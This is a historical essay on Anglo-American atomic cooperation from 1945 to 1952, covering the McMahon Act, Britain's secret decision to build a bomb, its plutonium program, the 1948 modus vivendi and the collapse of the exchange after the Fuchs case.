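Makins described the practical effects to Acheson early in 1947. Acheson's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Makins wanted each country's experts to see everything the other was doing but accepted that the Act ruled this out. Makins then offered a list of 12 or 14 technical obstacles that the British and Canadians had met, most of them at Chalk River. He said none would stop the work in the long run, but any of them might delay particular operations by six months or more. By this estimate exclusion did modest harm, but Makins was asking for a small favor and had reason to make it look small.

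He also suggested that the Act might not apply to information from before August 1946, which the United States should have shared while it still could. Acheson saw "no possible legal basis" for this. British scientists could not join even unclassified research on cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) at the University of California, because the university also did secret work.

Some military information still reached the British, including results from the American bomb tests at Bikini in the summer of 1946. Makins thought the British already knew as much as the Americans about building and using the bomb itself. He may have exaggerated a little, but British scientists had worked in most parts of Los Alamos and knew a good deal about the wartime designs. His list of obstacles suggests that the British missed production know-how most.

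The Act hardly changed cooperation on uranium. In February 1947, according to the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1947), Acheson told the other members that neither the committee nor the Combined Development Trust seemed likely to be affected for the present. The Atomic Energy Commission would take over the American side of the trust. In July 1946, while the House was considering the bill, the two governments had agreed to split all new ore equally. Britain had no plants to use its share and soon had far more than it needed, while the American program ran short of uranium, the only thing the United States still wanted from Britain.

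### The American case for exclusivity

American officials had serious reasons for refusing, besides wanting to keep an advantage. The United States had paid for and built the plants, and the Quebec Agreement had not promised to give Britain their designs after the war. On this view, Britain's 1946 request was new, and the American government was free to decide whether granting it was wise.

A plant in Britain would also have been vulnerable in a future war. An enemy could bomb it, or capture it along with its plutonium and American designs. Capture must have seemed a real risk to people who had seen Germany overrun France in 1940.

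Helping Britain could also undermine American diplomacy at the United Nations. In June 1946 the United States proposed there that an international agency take over all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining to the production of fissile material, after which the United States would scrap its own bombs. Every new national plant would make this plan harder to carry out. If the Soviet government learned that Washington was secretly helping London build one, it would have good reason to think the offer insincere.

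The Americans were less careful about uranium. At its December 1945 meeting, the Combined Policy Committee reaffirmed its aim of securing exclusive control of uranium deposits everywhere, at least until a wider arrangement was possible. If secret cooperation on information would undermine the UN talks, secret cooperation to corner the world's ore could too. Attlee was right to call this inconsistent. The Americans could have replied that the trust dated from 1944 and needed no new agreement, but that would have answered only the legal objection.

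Their best argument was security, and later events strengthened it. Klaus Fuchs, who left Los Alamos to head theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center, was a Soviet spy. So was Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, signed the minutes of the February 1947 meeting, and defected to the Soviet Union in 1951. If the exchange had continued in full, new American plant data would have gone to the places where they worked. But in 1946 Congress knew only about Nunn May, and Fuchs had stolen his most valuable information at Los Alamos, under Groves's own security system.

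### Did Congress act in ignorance?

Congress knew that the bomb had been a joint project. On August 6, *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (1945) had described Britain's part in it, and the New York Times printed the account. The Truman Library's photograph *President Harry S. Truman Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*, taken on November 15, shows McMahon standing behind Truman, Attlee and King, so he almost certainly knew that Britain and Canada had a special position.

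Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised Britain. As late as February 1947, Acheson was still discussing what to do if the administration had to tell the congressional committees about the wartime agreements. The administration knew the terms and kept them secret. Bush sat on the Combined Policy Committee, Groves was one of its secretaries, and Attlee's protests reached Truman while the bill was moving through Congress. Truman could have told a few leading senators in confidence.

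It is less clear that knowing about the wartime agreement would have led Congress to change the law. The main evidence is McMahon's remark to Churchill in 1952 that there would then have been no Act. But McMahon was talking to the man who had negotiated the agreement, and he was speaking for a whole Congress six years later. If senators had asked in 1946 what the United States had promised, Truman would presumably have told them what he told Attlee, that it had no duty to help Britain with atomic plants. They would also have learned that Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb, which was likely to anger them.

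If Congress had known of the Quebec terms when it was drafting the Act, it might have added a clause allowing limited exchange with wartime partners. But after it learned of them in 1947, it still did not allow weapon information to go to Britain again until the 1950s.

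## Britain's secret decision and the program it started, 1945 to 1952

On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Attlee set up a small committee of ministers to handle atomic policy. It was designated GEN 75, but Attlee called it the Atom Bomb Committee. Its first members included Bevin; Herbert Morrison, Attlee's deputy; and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and John Wilmot, the minister of supply, joined later. The committee did not report to the full cabinet, and ministers outside it may not have known it existed. Attlee still consulted more people than Churchill had. In the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy points out that Churchill never took the bomb to a cabinet committee during the war and refused even to tell the ministers in charge of the army, navy and air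 force.

Attlee wrote the committee's first paper himself, on August 28. He argued that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city," much as Frisch and Peierls had in 1940. He also hoped for international control. A month later he wrote to Truman that the decisions ahead were vital to the survival of civilization. The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'* quotes the letter. In December the chiefs of staff, who headed the armed services, estimated, far too optimistically, that Britain and Canada together could be making 60 bombs a year by 1950.

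### Plants before a decision

GEN 75 approved the main plant for a bomb more than a year before ministers formally decided to make one. In the fall of 1945 it backed an atomic research center, which Attlee announced publicly and which was located at Harwell, a former airfield near Oxford. In November Churchill, now leader of the opposition, told the House of Commons he took it as already agreed that Britain would make atomic bombs. According to History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), nobody challenged him. American officials also knew about the plans in advance. Minutes published by the Office of the Historian show the Combined Policy Committee discussing a possible British reactor, and the uranium it would need, before GEN 75 had approved one.

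On December 18, GEN 75 approved a reactor to make plutonium. Scientists who had stayed in Britain during the war favored enriched uranium, while those who had worked in America favored plutonium as the more efficient explosive. Ministers chose plutonium, the route British scientists understood least, because a reactor and separation plant could make enough for fifteen bombs a year for about £20 million, less than an enrichment plant with the same output would cost. They ordered one reactor "with the highest urgency and importance" but put off a second because skilled workers and materials were scarce.

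Lord Portal, the wartime head of the Royal Air Force, took charge of the program in March 1946 and soon had doubts about the reactor. Neutrons gradually displace the atoms in a reactor's graphite and distort it. This problem, known as the Wigner effect, had forced the Americans to cut back operations at Hanford. In May Groves advised Portal not to build a reactor at all.

That month Attlee and Portal also briefed the Commonwealth prime ministers in secret. According to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers* (1946), Attlee said that much of Britain's information came from American and Canadian sources, so Britain had to agree with those governments on how to use it. Portal expected the first uranium metal around the end of 1947, and expected that a reactor would need a year's production before it could start. The visitors from Australia, New Zealand and South Africa probably learned more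 about the plants that day than most of Attlee's cabinet knew.

In July 1946 the chiefs of staff recommended that Britain acquire atomic weapons, and the cabinet's Defence Committee agreed. On August 9, eight days after Truman signed the McMahon Act, Lord Tedder, the head of the air force, formally requested a bomb. It had to weigh no more than 10,000 pounds and measure at most 24 feet by 5 feet so that a new jet bomber could carry it. The chiefs wanted 200 bombs by 1957, far more than could be made with a single reactor producing enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year.

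### Bevin and the Union Jack

On October 25, 1946, GEN 75 met to consider a gaseous diffusion plant that would enrich uranium and cost £30 million to £40 million over five years. Dalton and Cripps argued that the economy could not afford it, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, and the meeting was about to turn the plant down when Bevin arrived late. He insisted that Britain had to have "this thing" whatever it cost, with a "bloody Union Jack" on top, and the committee approved the plant.

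Bevin's remark is not in the minutes. It comes from Sir Michael Perrin, Portal's deputy, who was at the meeting and described it on the BBC program *Timewatch* on September 29, 1982. Perrin recalled that Bevin had just come from a discussion with James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, and did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked at in the same way. Julian Lewis' *Book Review Cabinets and the Bomb* notes that this part of Bevin's reasoning came to light only in 1982. Cabinet minutes were usually dry, so the remark's absence from them is weak evidence against Perrin's account, but the exact words depend on his memory after almost 36 years. The list of those present is also uncertain. The historian M. R. D. Foot, in a review of Hennessy's work, names Attlee, Addison, Bevin, Cripps and Wilmot but not Dalton, who was one of the main objectors in Hennessy's account.

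The World Socialist Movement's *How they decided to have (and keep) the Bomb* quotes Portal telling Perrin that without Bevin "we wouldn't have had that bomb." Portal was probably wrong, because the committee was discussing an enrichment plant and had approved the plutonium reactor ten months earlier. Britain's first bomb used plutonium, and the enrichment plant did not produce highly enriched uranium until 1954, after the first test. Bevin saved the second route to fissile material and perhaps made his colleagues more determined.

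### The decision of January 8, 1947

Britain was now building or planning plants for both kinds of fissile material, and its air force had ordered a bomb, but no minister had authorized anyone to design one. On November 1, William Penney, the Los Alamos veteran who now ran the government's armament research, sent Portal a plan for a weapons section, which he had typed himself to keep it secret. Later that month Attlee told Bevin that the Americans should not think Britain needed their help, because it could manage without them and would do so if necessary.

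Portal took his proposal to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on January 8, 1947. Attlee, Bevin, Morrison and Wilmot attended, along with Lord Addison, the minister for the Commonwealth dominions, and A. V. Alexander, the minister of defence. Attlee left out Dalton and Cripps, who had objected to the cost in October, and History of Government considers their absence no coincidence. The six ministers agreed that "research and development work on atomic weapons should be undertaken" in special secrecy. They also agreed that Penney should lead it, though nobody told him until May.

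The minutes record Bevin saying, more diplomatically than Perrin remembered, that Britain could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of the new development. *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016) attributes nearly the same words to Attlee at a GEN 75 meeting on December 16, so the phrase was evidently circulating among ministers. Attlee gave another reason in 1961. The United States might have withdrawn into isolation again, and NATO, the alliance that committed it to defend western Europe, did not yet exist. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British program, agreed that if Britain wanted to be sure of an atomic deterrent in 1947, it had to make one itself.

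These were serious arguments, but nobody present was likely to weigh them against the cost, and the full cabinet had no chance to do so.

### What Parliament learned, and what the bomb cost

Parliament found out sixteen months later, on May 12, 1948, through a prearranged question. Hansard (1948), the official record of debates, shows that the exchange took less than a minute. George Jeger, a Labour member, asked whether the government was making enough progress on modern weapons. Alexander replied that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed." When Jeger asked for more information, Alexander refused, saying it would not be in the public interest. The government also used a D notice, an official warning to newspaper editors, to keep the design and location of atomic weapons out of print. In July 1949 another Labour member, Emrys Hughes, asked how much more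 the government proposed to spend on the bomb. Hansard (1949) records that Alexander had nothing to add to his answer of the year before.

Britain spent about £108 million on its atomic program between 1946 and 1953. The organization that built the plants spent £72 million of this, Harwell almost £27 million and the weapons establishment more than £9.5 million. Attlee's government put the program inside the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for all the armed forces. The program took up 11 percent of the ministry's spending over the period, so the government could hide it among the ministry's other expenditure. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed to find that Attlee had concealed about £100 million from Parliament, and he asked his officials to explain how.

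The bomb was cheap by military standards. It cost roughly £15 million a year, compared with a 1948 defense budget of £600 million. But Dalton and Cripps had good reason to object, because it used engineers, steel and construction workers when Britain was very short of all three. The war had destroyed about 250,000 homes and damaged three million more. In early 1947, around the time of the decision, factories stopped work because they had no coal. The government was living on loans of $3.75 billion from the United States and $1.25 billion from Canada, and had spent most of the money by August.

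The physicist Patrick Blackett objected to the bomb itself and sent GEN 75 a paper arguing strongly against building one in Britain. He regarded the Soviet Union as peaceful and the United States as the likelier aggressor, which made it easy for the Foreign Office to dismiss his ideas as "dangerous and misleading rubbish." His view of Stalin's intentions was naive, and it probably kept ministers from taking the rest of his argument seriously.

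Henry Tizard was harder to dismiss, because he did not underrate the weapon. He had led the government's study of future warfare, which estimated in July 1946 that 30 to 120 accurately delivered Soviet bombs could make Britain collapse without an invasion. He became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence that November and tried to gain some control over atomic policy, but Portal had direct access to the prime minister, and Tizard did not succeed. In 1949 he warned that Britain was no longer a great power, and that if it went on behaving like one it would soon cease to be a great nation. Penney, by contrast, wrote in 1951 that making an atomic bomb was the test of a first-class power.

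### Making plutonium

Three men ran the technical work. John Cockcroft, who had directed the Montreal laboratory, led research at Harwell, which did not come under Portal's control until 1950. Christopher Hinton, an engineer from Imperial Chemical Industries, built the plants from an office at Risley in Lancashire, and Penney designed the bomb.

| Site | Task | Began operating |
|---|---|---|
| Harwell | Research reactors | August 1947 and July 1948 |
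| Springfields | Making uranium metal | October 1948 |
| Windscale | Two plutonium reactors | October 1950 and June 1951 |
| Windscale | Extracting plutonium from used fuel | February 1952 |
| Capenhurst | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | 1953 |

The uranium factory at Springfields started about ten months later than Portal had told the Commonwealth prime ministers to expect. A small British plant could already make uranium metal, but it needed uranium oxide, and the McMahon Act stopped the United States from exporting any.

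Hinton's engineers had no enriched uranium or heavy water, so the reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, had to use natural uranium and graphite, like the American reactors at Hanford. At first the engineers also planned to cool them with water. But water absorbs neutrons, so a sudden loss of water would speed up the chain reaction just as the fuel lost its cooling, and the core might melt. The Americans had dealt with this danger by building in a remote place. In Britain the only suitable places were in the north and west of Scotland.

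By April 1947 Hinton had persuaded Portal to use gas instead. The engineers preferred helium, but most of the supply came from the United States, which under the McMahon Act would not provide it for making weapons. They settled on air, which fans blew through the core and out of a chimney. This was one of the few points where the Act directly changed the British design. In October 1957 one of the air-cooled reactors caught fire, and both had to close. Helium does not support burning, so a helium-cooled reactor could not have burned in the same way.

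Some American nuclear knowledge still reached Britain after the cutoff. Walter Zinn, a leading American reactor designer, visited in 1948 and passed on crucial information about the Wigner effect. Workers were already cutting the graphite blocks for Windscale, and the engineers had to change the layout. British designers also made errors in their calculations, so the finished reactors produced less plutonium than planned.

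British scientists had expected extracting the plutonium to be the hardest part, since Groves had kept them away from that work. Workers pushed cans of uranium through the reactor and out the far side into water, where the cans stayed for 150 days while the most intense radioactivity died down. Less than half a percent of the uranium had become plutonium. The Americans at Hanford separated the plutonium by a process that left the uranium hard to recover. The team in Montreal had devised an alternative method, dissolving the fuel in nitric acid and drawing off the plutonium with a solvent. They had tried it on a single used fuel rod from Hanford, which yielded 20 milligrams.

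Hinton built a full-scale plant based on that experiment and some further work at a pilot plant in Canada. It opened on schedule, ran for twelve years and exceeded its targets. Exclusion may have helped Britain in this case, because a copy of the Hanford plant would have wasted uranium.

### Building the bomb from memory

Penney's team started with more knowledge, though most of it was in people's heads. When the McMahon Act took effect, British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days before. The team decided to keep its design as close as possible to the American implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Several members had worked on that bomb and remembered the arrangement of explosive lenses well enough for specialists at Woolwich, the old arsenal in London, to develop and machine British versions.

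The British knew less about some of the smaller parts. All the lenses have to go off at almost the same instant, so the Americans had invented a detonator in which a surge of current makes a thin wire explode. The British had to develop their own, along with the firing circuits. They also needed an initiator, a device at the center of the bomb that releases neutrons at the moment of greatest compression. It contained polonium, an intensely radioactive element that nobody on the British mission had worked with. They were alarmed to discover that specks of it could propel themselves through the air. Half of any batch decays in 138 days, so they could not stockpile it, and the plant to extract it opened only in June 1952.

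Plutonium metal was another gap in British knowledge. It changes its crystal structure easily, and in some forms it is very hard to shape. British metallurgists decided to add gallium to keep it workable, but they could not confirm that this would succeed until they got some plutonium in 1951. Even the uranium shell around the core was hard to make, because they lacked machine tools and molds.

Penney had asked for about 220 people, but by mid-1948 he needed nearly 500, so the government took staff from other weapons projects and canceled some of those projects. In 1950 the team began moving to Aldermaston, a former airfield west of London.

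The finished bomb was more than a copy, because it used an alternative design that Fuchs produced in 1948. The design left an air gap between the uranium shell and the plutonium core, so that the shell gathered speed before it struck the core. Fuchs, who also did many of the physics calculations at Harwell, was a Soviet spy, and his arrest in February 1950 helped to wreck Britain's hopes of renewed American cooperation.

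### The test of October 3, 1952

The British had wanted to use the American test site in the Pacific. When that proved impossible, they chose the Monte Bello Islands, off the northwest coast of Australia, and the Australian government agreed in May 1951. Churchill authorized the test that December, soon after he returned to office, and announced it in February 1952. Because the Windscale reactors were behind schedule, the staff had to take extraordinary measures to get enough plutonium to Penney by August 1. Improvements to the design reduced the amount he needed by 15 percent.

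The bomb exploded on October 3, 1952, inside the hull of HMS *Plym*, a frigate anchored off the islands. Its estimated yield was 25 kilotons, equivalent to 25,000 tons of TNT. The explosion left a crater 300 meters across in the seabed. Britain was now the third nuclear power, after the United States and the Soviet Union. On November 1 the Americans tested their first hydrogen bomb, which was about 400 times as powerful as the British bomb.

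Britain did not yet have a usable weapon. The air force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but had no aircraft that could carry them until the Valiant bomber arrived in 1955. The government had given the bomb a higher priority than the bomber.

There does not seem to be an accepted figure for how long the American cutoff delayed the British program. Churchill told the Commons in March 1955 that the breakdown in exchange had forced Britain to "start again independently," and he credited Attlee with reducing the delay, but he did not say how long it was (International Churchill Society, 1955).

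The program's dates suggest a rough limit on how long the cutoff delayed the bomb. The bomb had to wait for plutonium, and Windscale cast the first piece at the end of March 1952, six months before the test. GEN 75 had approved a reactor in December 1945, but construction did not start until September 1947. Part of those 21 months was spent on questions that American engineers could have answered, and the separation process took further years to develop. With full access to American designs and advice, the British might have saved a year, perhaps two. They would still have been short of skilled workers and materials, and a water-cooled reactor like those at Hanford would have needed a site in the far north. A delay of one or two years is consistent with what Makins had told Acheson in early 1947.

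## The 1948 modus vivendi and the failed bargain of 1949 and 1950

The American government reopened talks on atomic cooperation twice while Britain was building its plants. It first did so in 1947 because it needed British uranium and wanted to get rid of a wartime promise that Congress had just discovered.

### Uranium and the consent clause

On May 5, 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission surprised the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the senators and representatives who oversaw it, by reporting that American plants could not run without ore from the Belgian Congo and that half of this ore was going to Britain. On May 12 Acheson surprised them again by disclosing the clause of the Quebec Agreement that barred either country from using the bomb without the other's consent. The Republican senators Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the joint committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate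 Foreign Relations Committee, were "shocked and outraged," according to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission.

The consent clause was fairly easy to deal with. Makins had told Acheson in early 1947 that he saw no reason to keep the wartime agreements if the two governments could settle everything else.

Uranium was the harder issue. In September the commission's staff calculated that American plants could operate at only a fraction of capacity without Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons and its share of Congo ore. With the UN negotiations deadlocked, the Americans also had less reason to refuse Britain help.

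Hickenlooper and Vandenberg wanted Britain to give up its ore in return for American economic aid. George Marshall, the secretary of state, and George Kennan, his head of policy planning, decided to keep the two matters separate because news of such a trade could ruin both. But Vandenberg did not drop the idea, and the administration needed his support for the Marshall Plan, its program of aid to Europe. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Vandenberg's warning in November that he would propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. When the Combined Policy Committee met on December 10, Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor, explained that the Americans had hurried to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on European aid. Britain had spent most of its American loan by then, and its delegates almost certainly understood that further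 aid could depend on the talks.

American officials did not agree on what they were offering in return. Forrestal hoped giving the British information would keep them from building their own plants. The British probably wanted the information to build those plants, but nobody raised this when the officials met on November 5.

### What each side got

According to Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, the British delegates arrived with instructions not to ship a single pound of their stockpile. The Americans showed them calculations of how much ore each country needed. The calculations were so complicated that Makins and his colleague flew home to explain them, and the British government gave way. The committee approved the modus vivendi on January 7, 1948.

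The United States would get all the Congo's production for 1948 and 1949, and could draw on the British stockpile if that was not enough. The wartime agreements lapsed, apart from joint procurement and a few other working arrangements. Britain lost its right of consent and Roosevelt's promise of "full collaboration" after the war. It also escaped the clause that let the president set its commercial terms, a real gain but of little immediate use.

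In return, the three governments would exchange information in nine fields:

1. subjects covered by a common guide to declassification
2. health and safety
3. research uses of isotopes
4. the fundamental properties of the elements
5. detection of distant nuclear explosions
6. the fundamental properties of reactor materials
7. extraction chemistry
8. natural-uranium reactors designed to produce useful power
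9. experience with low-power research reactors

The list left out bomb design, uranium enrichment and the big plutonium reactors at Hanford. Lovett told the Joint Committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor." He was trying to win over suspicious senators, but the terms did favor the United States. Britain gave up a veto that it had hardly used and that Congress would probably not have respected. The uranium mattered more, because it was the only thing Britain had that the Americans badly wanted. Britain kept some leverage because the allocation lasted only two years.

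The arrangement also had to fit the McMahon Act. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, and Herbert Marks, its general counsel, relied on the commission's duty to control restricted data in the interest of "the common defense and security." They argued that the commission could allow an exchange if the military found that it would strengthen American defense. Gordon Dean, a lawyer who joined the commission in 1949, disagreed. He thought the Act's ban still applied to any information of industrial significance, even if sharing it also helped defense. Dean's reading fits the Act better, since a design for a power reactor is plainly industrial. But the Joint Committee had followed the talks without objecting, and that was enough for the arrangement to go ahead for the time being.

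The governments recorded the agreement in the committee's minutes to avoid registering it with the UN. The State Department's lawyers advised that an informal, temporary arrangement did not need the Senate's approval. Edmund Gullion, an American diplomat, suggested calling it a modus vivendi. The phrase made the British and Canadians uneasy because diplomats mostly used it for adversaries who had to get along, though Gullion privately thought it accurate.

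### How little passed through it

The exchange under the modus vivendi began well. Zinn visited Britain in 1948 and helped British engineers with the Wigner effect, but he was startled when Cockcroft acknowledged that the planned British reactors were meant to make plutonium. Other American officials should have realized this earlier, because in March Donald Maclean, who had helped draft the agreement, had told Gullion that Britain was developing atomic weapons.

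Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, wanted to reconsider the whole arrangement. He did not object to Britain having atomic bombs, but he did not want it to make them, because secrets might leak or an invader might capture the plants. Lovett answered that the Americans had assumed all along that Britain would work on weapons. In July the commission approved an exchange on reactor materials over Strauss's dissent.

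James Fisk, the commission's research director, authorized Cyril Smith to discuss "basic metallurgy of plutonium" at Harwell during a family trip to Europe. Smith was a British-born metallurgist who had worked on plutonium for the American bomb. Fisk thought of plutonium as a possible reactor fuel, but its metallurgy was also one of the things Penney's weapon designers most needed to learn. Strauss saw the authorization on August 12 and contacted Hickenlooper, who went to Forrestal's office with Vandenberg that morning to complain. The commission's acting chairman sent repeated cables to England and reached Smith the next day, when he returned from touring Scotland and the Lake District. Smith had not yet been to Harwell, so he had disclosed no secrets, but the episode badly damaged the Joint Committee's trust in the program.

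A few weeks later the British asked to exchange information on weapons. The American chiefs of staff told their own government that an exchange would require Britain to have no plants, fissile material or stocks of ore at home. American officials advised the British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, to wait until after the presidential election, and then to wait until Congress had organized itself.

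Even the approved fields produced little exchange. In the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948), an American official regretted that work on detecting distant explosions had not started. Cockcroft complained in September 1949 that some fields had seen no exchange. By then Zinn was refusing to discuss classified subjects with British visitors until someone clarified the rules. Hansard (1949) records that the British government publicly admitted only to exchanges on "a limited number of topics." The uranium arrangement worked much better, and Arneson later wrote that the United States consistently got most of the available ore.

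### The American plan to concentrate production

By early 1949 hardly anyone in Washington wanted to keep the modus vivendi as it was, and the uranium agreement would expire at the end of the year. In January officials met at Princeton with Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. They concluded that helping Britain would not affect when the Soviets got the bomb and that trying to block the British program was pointless. But they still disliked the idea of British plants, because the plants would be exposed to attack, use scarce ore less efficiently, and waste British money and engineers on duplicating American work.

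They proposed to share everything, including weapon designs, if the allies put their plants where strategy required, which in practice meant North America. By March the State Department, the Defense Department and the commission had turned the idea into a policy. Under it, large plants and weapon factories would be in the United States and Canada as far as practicable. Britain would store the nuclear parts of bombs only as common war plans required. The British and Canadian programs together would use no more than 10 percent of the available ore over five years.

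Truman approved the policy but needed support from Congress. On July 14 he invited its leading members to Blair House. Vandenberg complained that the Americans would be bailing out the British again. He asked whether the United States could make all the bombs and set some aside for Britain, an idea that Acheson, now secretary of state, dismissed as completely unrealistic. Five months later American negotiators were proposing a similar arrangement. When Acheson met the full Joint Committee on July 20, angry questions kept him from reading out the plan. The administration could open talks only after promising to keep the committee informed.

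### The Soviet test

In early September American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The talks with Britain and Canada opened on September 20, while the Americans were still absorbing the news.

The Soviet test weakened the argument for secrecy, which had failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Acheson found the Joint Committee much friendlier in October, and his account of the talks satisfied even Hickenlooper. But the test also gave the Americans a stronger reason to concentrate production in the United States. If war might come within a few years, the number of bombs ready at the start would matter most, and American factories could make them fastest.

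The British asked for full cooperation and a complete program of their own. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949), they believed they already had the resources and information to make and test a bomb. All three countries agreed there would be enough uranium for an expanded American program and for two British reactors and a small enrichment plant. This greatly weakened the American argument about scarce ore, at least if Britain built nothing larger. In November three American officials visited the British sites and reported that the two reactors were too far along to stop. They recommended pressing Britain to give up a planned third reactor and limit enrichment to a pilot plant.

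### What London was ready to give up

The two governments exchanged three sets of terms in the following weeks.

| | British proposal, late November | American proposal, December 2 | British reply, December 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in Britain | Everything needed to make bombs from ore | Two reactors, plants to process their fuel, and research at Harwell | Two reactors and a low-enrichment plant, with freedom to change the program within Britain's ore allocation |
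| Weapon work | Development and manufacture in Britain | British scientists join the American program; Britain may make parts if this does not hurt the joint effort | Staff and program merge with the American ones for the critical next three years; Britain may continue work that does not take needed staff from the joint effort |
| Finished bombs | Some in British hands, ready for use | American bombs in exchange for British plutonium | American bombs for plutonium, with a limited number in Britain and any others in Canada at Britain's disposal |

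Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, made the American case. In remarks that Arneson sent to the British, Wilson emphasized how much the Americans had learned since the war and how much they could now produce (*The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*, 1949). He argued that a few leading British scientists could quickly improve a large stockpile if they worked in the United States, whereas at home they would spend several years building factories. Wilson acknowledged that the plan would curtail British weapon work but promised that no part of the American program would be closed to the British.

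Penney thought the plan logical if the two countries were one, but the main difficulty was that they were not. Under it, Britain would probably have got better bombs, and got them sooner, than it did by building its own. But it would have depended on American factories for every bomb, and the Americans wanted British-held bombs used only under common war plans. Attlee's ministers had started their own program largely to avoid that kind of dependence. Cockcroft and Penney warned Wilson that Britain would eventually want its own weapon establishment.

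Even so, London made a large concession in its December 29 reply. It agreed to send its scarce weapon scientists to America for three years, which would have delayed a British bomb considerably. But it did not agree to give up the bomb, and because it would keep its reactors and the right to do some weapon work, it could have resumed its program later with everything its scientists had learned in the United States. Some American officials suspected that this was the purpose of the three-year limit, and they may have been right.

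The press made the concession sound larger. On December 14, two weeks before the British reply, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), a United Press story, reported that Britain and Canada were willing to give up making bombs altogether. The same day, according to Hansard (1949), a minister told the Commons only that exploratory talks were continuing.

In Washington the atomic commissioners disliked the reply. Strauss pointed out that it did not mention common war plans, and Dean wondered how to justify to American industry the sharing of civilian reactor designs. State Department officials were more hopeful. On January 18, 1950, they thought that Britain had come close to the American position on weapons, and that disagreements about storage and the three-year limit were negotiable. They were less sure about Britain's wish to build more plants later, but noted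 that Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Britain was already giving that advantage away, because the two sides had assigned all of the Congo's 1950 production to the United States, with some reservations, without waiting for the larger agreement.

### Fuchs

On February 2, 1950, Strauss interrupted a commission meeting to ask for a closed session. Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He had handed over the plans of the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos, according to Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. On March 1 a London court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum for the offense.

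McMahon told the Joint Committee, which he now chaired, "Apparently we are in a hell of a mess." Another member, Eugene Millikin, said they would have to check whether any secrets were left, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive. Other members of Congress expected stronger opposition to sharing weapon secrets with Britain and Canada.

The Fuchs case was especially damaging to this agreement because the Americans had offered British scientists access to everything, and Congress would almost certainly have had to change the law to allow it. Fuchs was the kind of scientist the Americans would have admitted. He had come to Washington in November 1947 for the three countries' declassification conference, shortly before the modus vivendi talks. After his arrest, no president could easily ask Congress to open Los Alamos to the British again.

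Hewlett and Duncan doubt that the agreement would have succeeded even without him. Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal as secretary of defense, had already complained that even the modus vivendi was illegal, and the Joint Committee had nearly revolted in July over the idea of talks. The two governments also disagreed on other matters. History of Government notes that Washington wanted Britain to join a European bloc and showed little interest in Bevin's call for a Marshall Plan for Asia. The negotiators might well have reached an agreement in the spring of 1950, but Congress would probably have rejected it or cut it down.

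### The last attempts, 1950 to 1952

Britain soon had reason to regret losing its right of consent. At a press conference on November 30, 1950, during the Korean War, Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China. Attlee went to Washington, where Truman told him on December 7 that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing. Truman explained that writing down a man's word did not make it any better, according to Jessup (1950) in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

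Truman's advisers objected the next day. Lovett reminded the others how hard they had worked to end the consent clause, and Arneson drafted two sentences for the public communiqué to replace what the president had said. The Americans then asked the British to delete Truman's promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

The law changed only slightly. The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) approved a proposal to let it decide when Americans could help produce fissile material abroad. In October 1951 Congress passed an amendment that allowed the commission to share some restricted data on refining uranium, reactors and the production of fissile material, under strict conditions. The amendment still barred sharing data on the design and manufacture of weapons. It dealt with part of the legal problem Dean had pointed out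 in 1949, but Dean, now the commission's chairman, expected exchanges with Britain to remain very difficult.

British officials also hoped to test their first bomb at the new American site in Nevada, but the two governments did not agree on terms, and the test took place in Australia. In February 1951 the defense minister, Emanuel Shinwell, told the Commons that the United States had not admitted foreign observers to its atomic tests since the 1946 Act (Hansard, 1951). Raymond Blackburn, a member of Parliament, called this "utterly wrong and utterly ungenerous." In a later exchange, Shinwell declined to say anything that might make relations worse (Hansard, 1951).

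Churchill tried a personal appeal when he visited Truman in January 1952. He had won over Roosevelt in much the same way in 1943, but Truman could not restore the wartime exchange without Congress. The Office of the Historian records that Lovett, by then secretary of defense, did brief Churchill's military advisers on atomic armaments at the Pentagon on January 18. The two governments also announced that any use of American air bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. This restored a little of the control Britain had surrendered in 1948, but only over bombers flying from its own territory.

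## Would Britain have built a bomb without the McMahon Act?

Most historians of the British program do not think the McMahon Act drove Britain to build a bomb, even though Attlee's ministers formally decided to develop one five months after Truman signed the Act. Some of the disagreement among historians comes from mixing up three questions: whether Britain would have built a bomb if the Americans had gone on sharing, when it would have had one, and how independent its program would have been.

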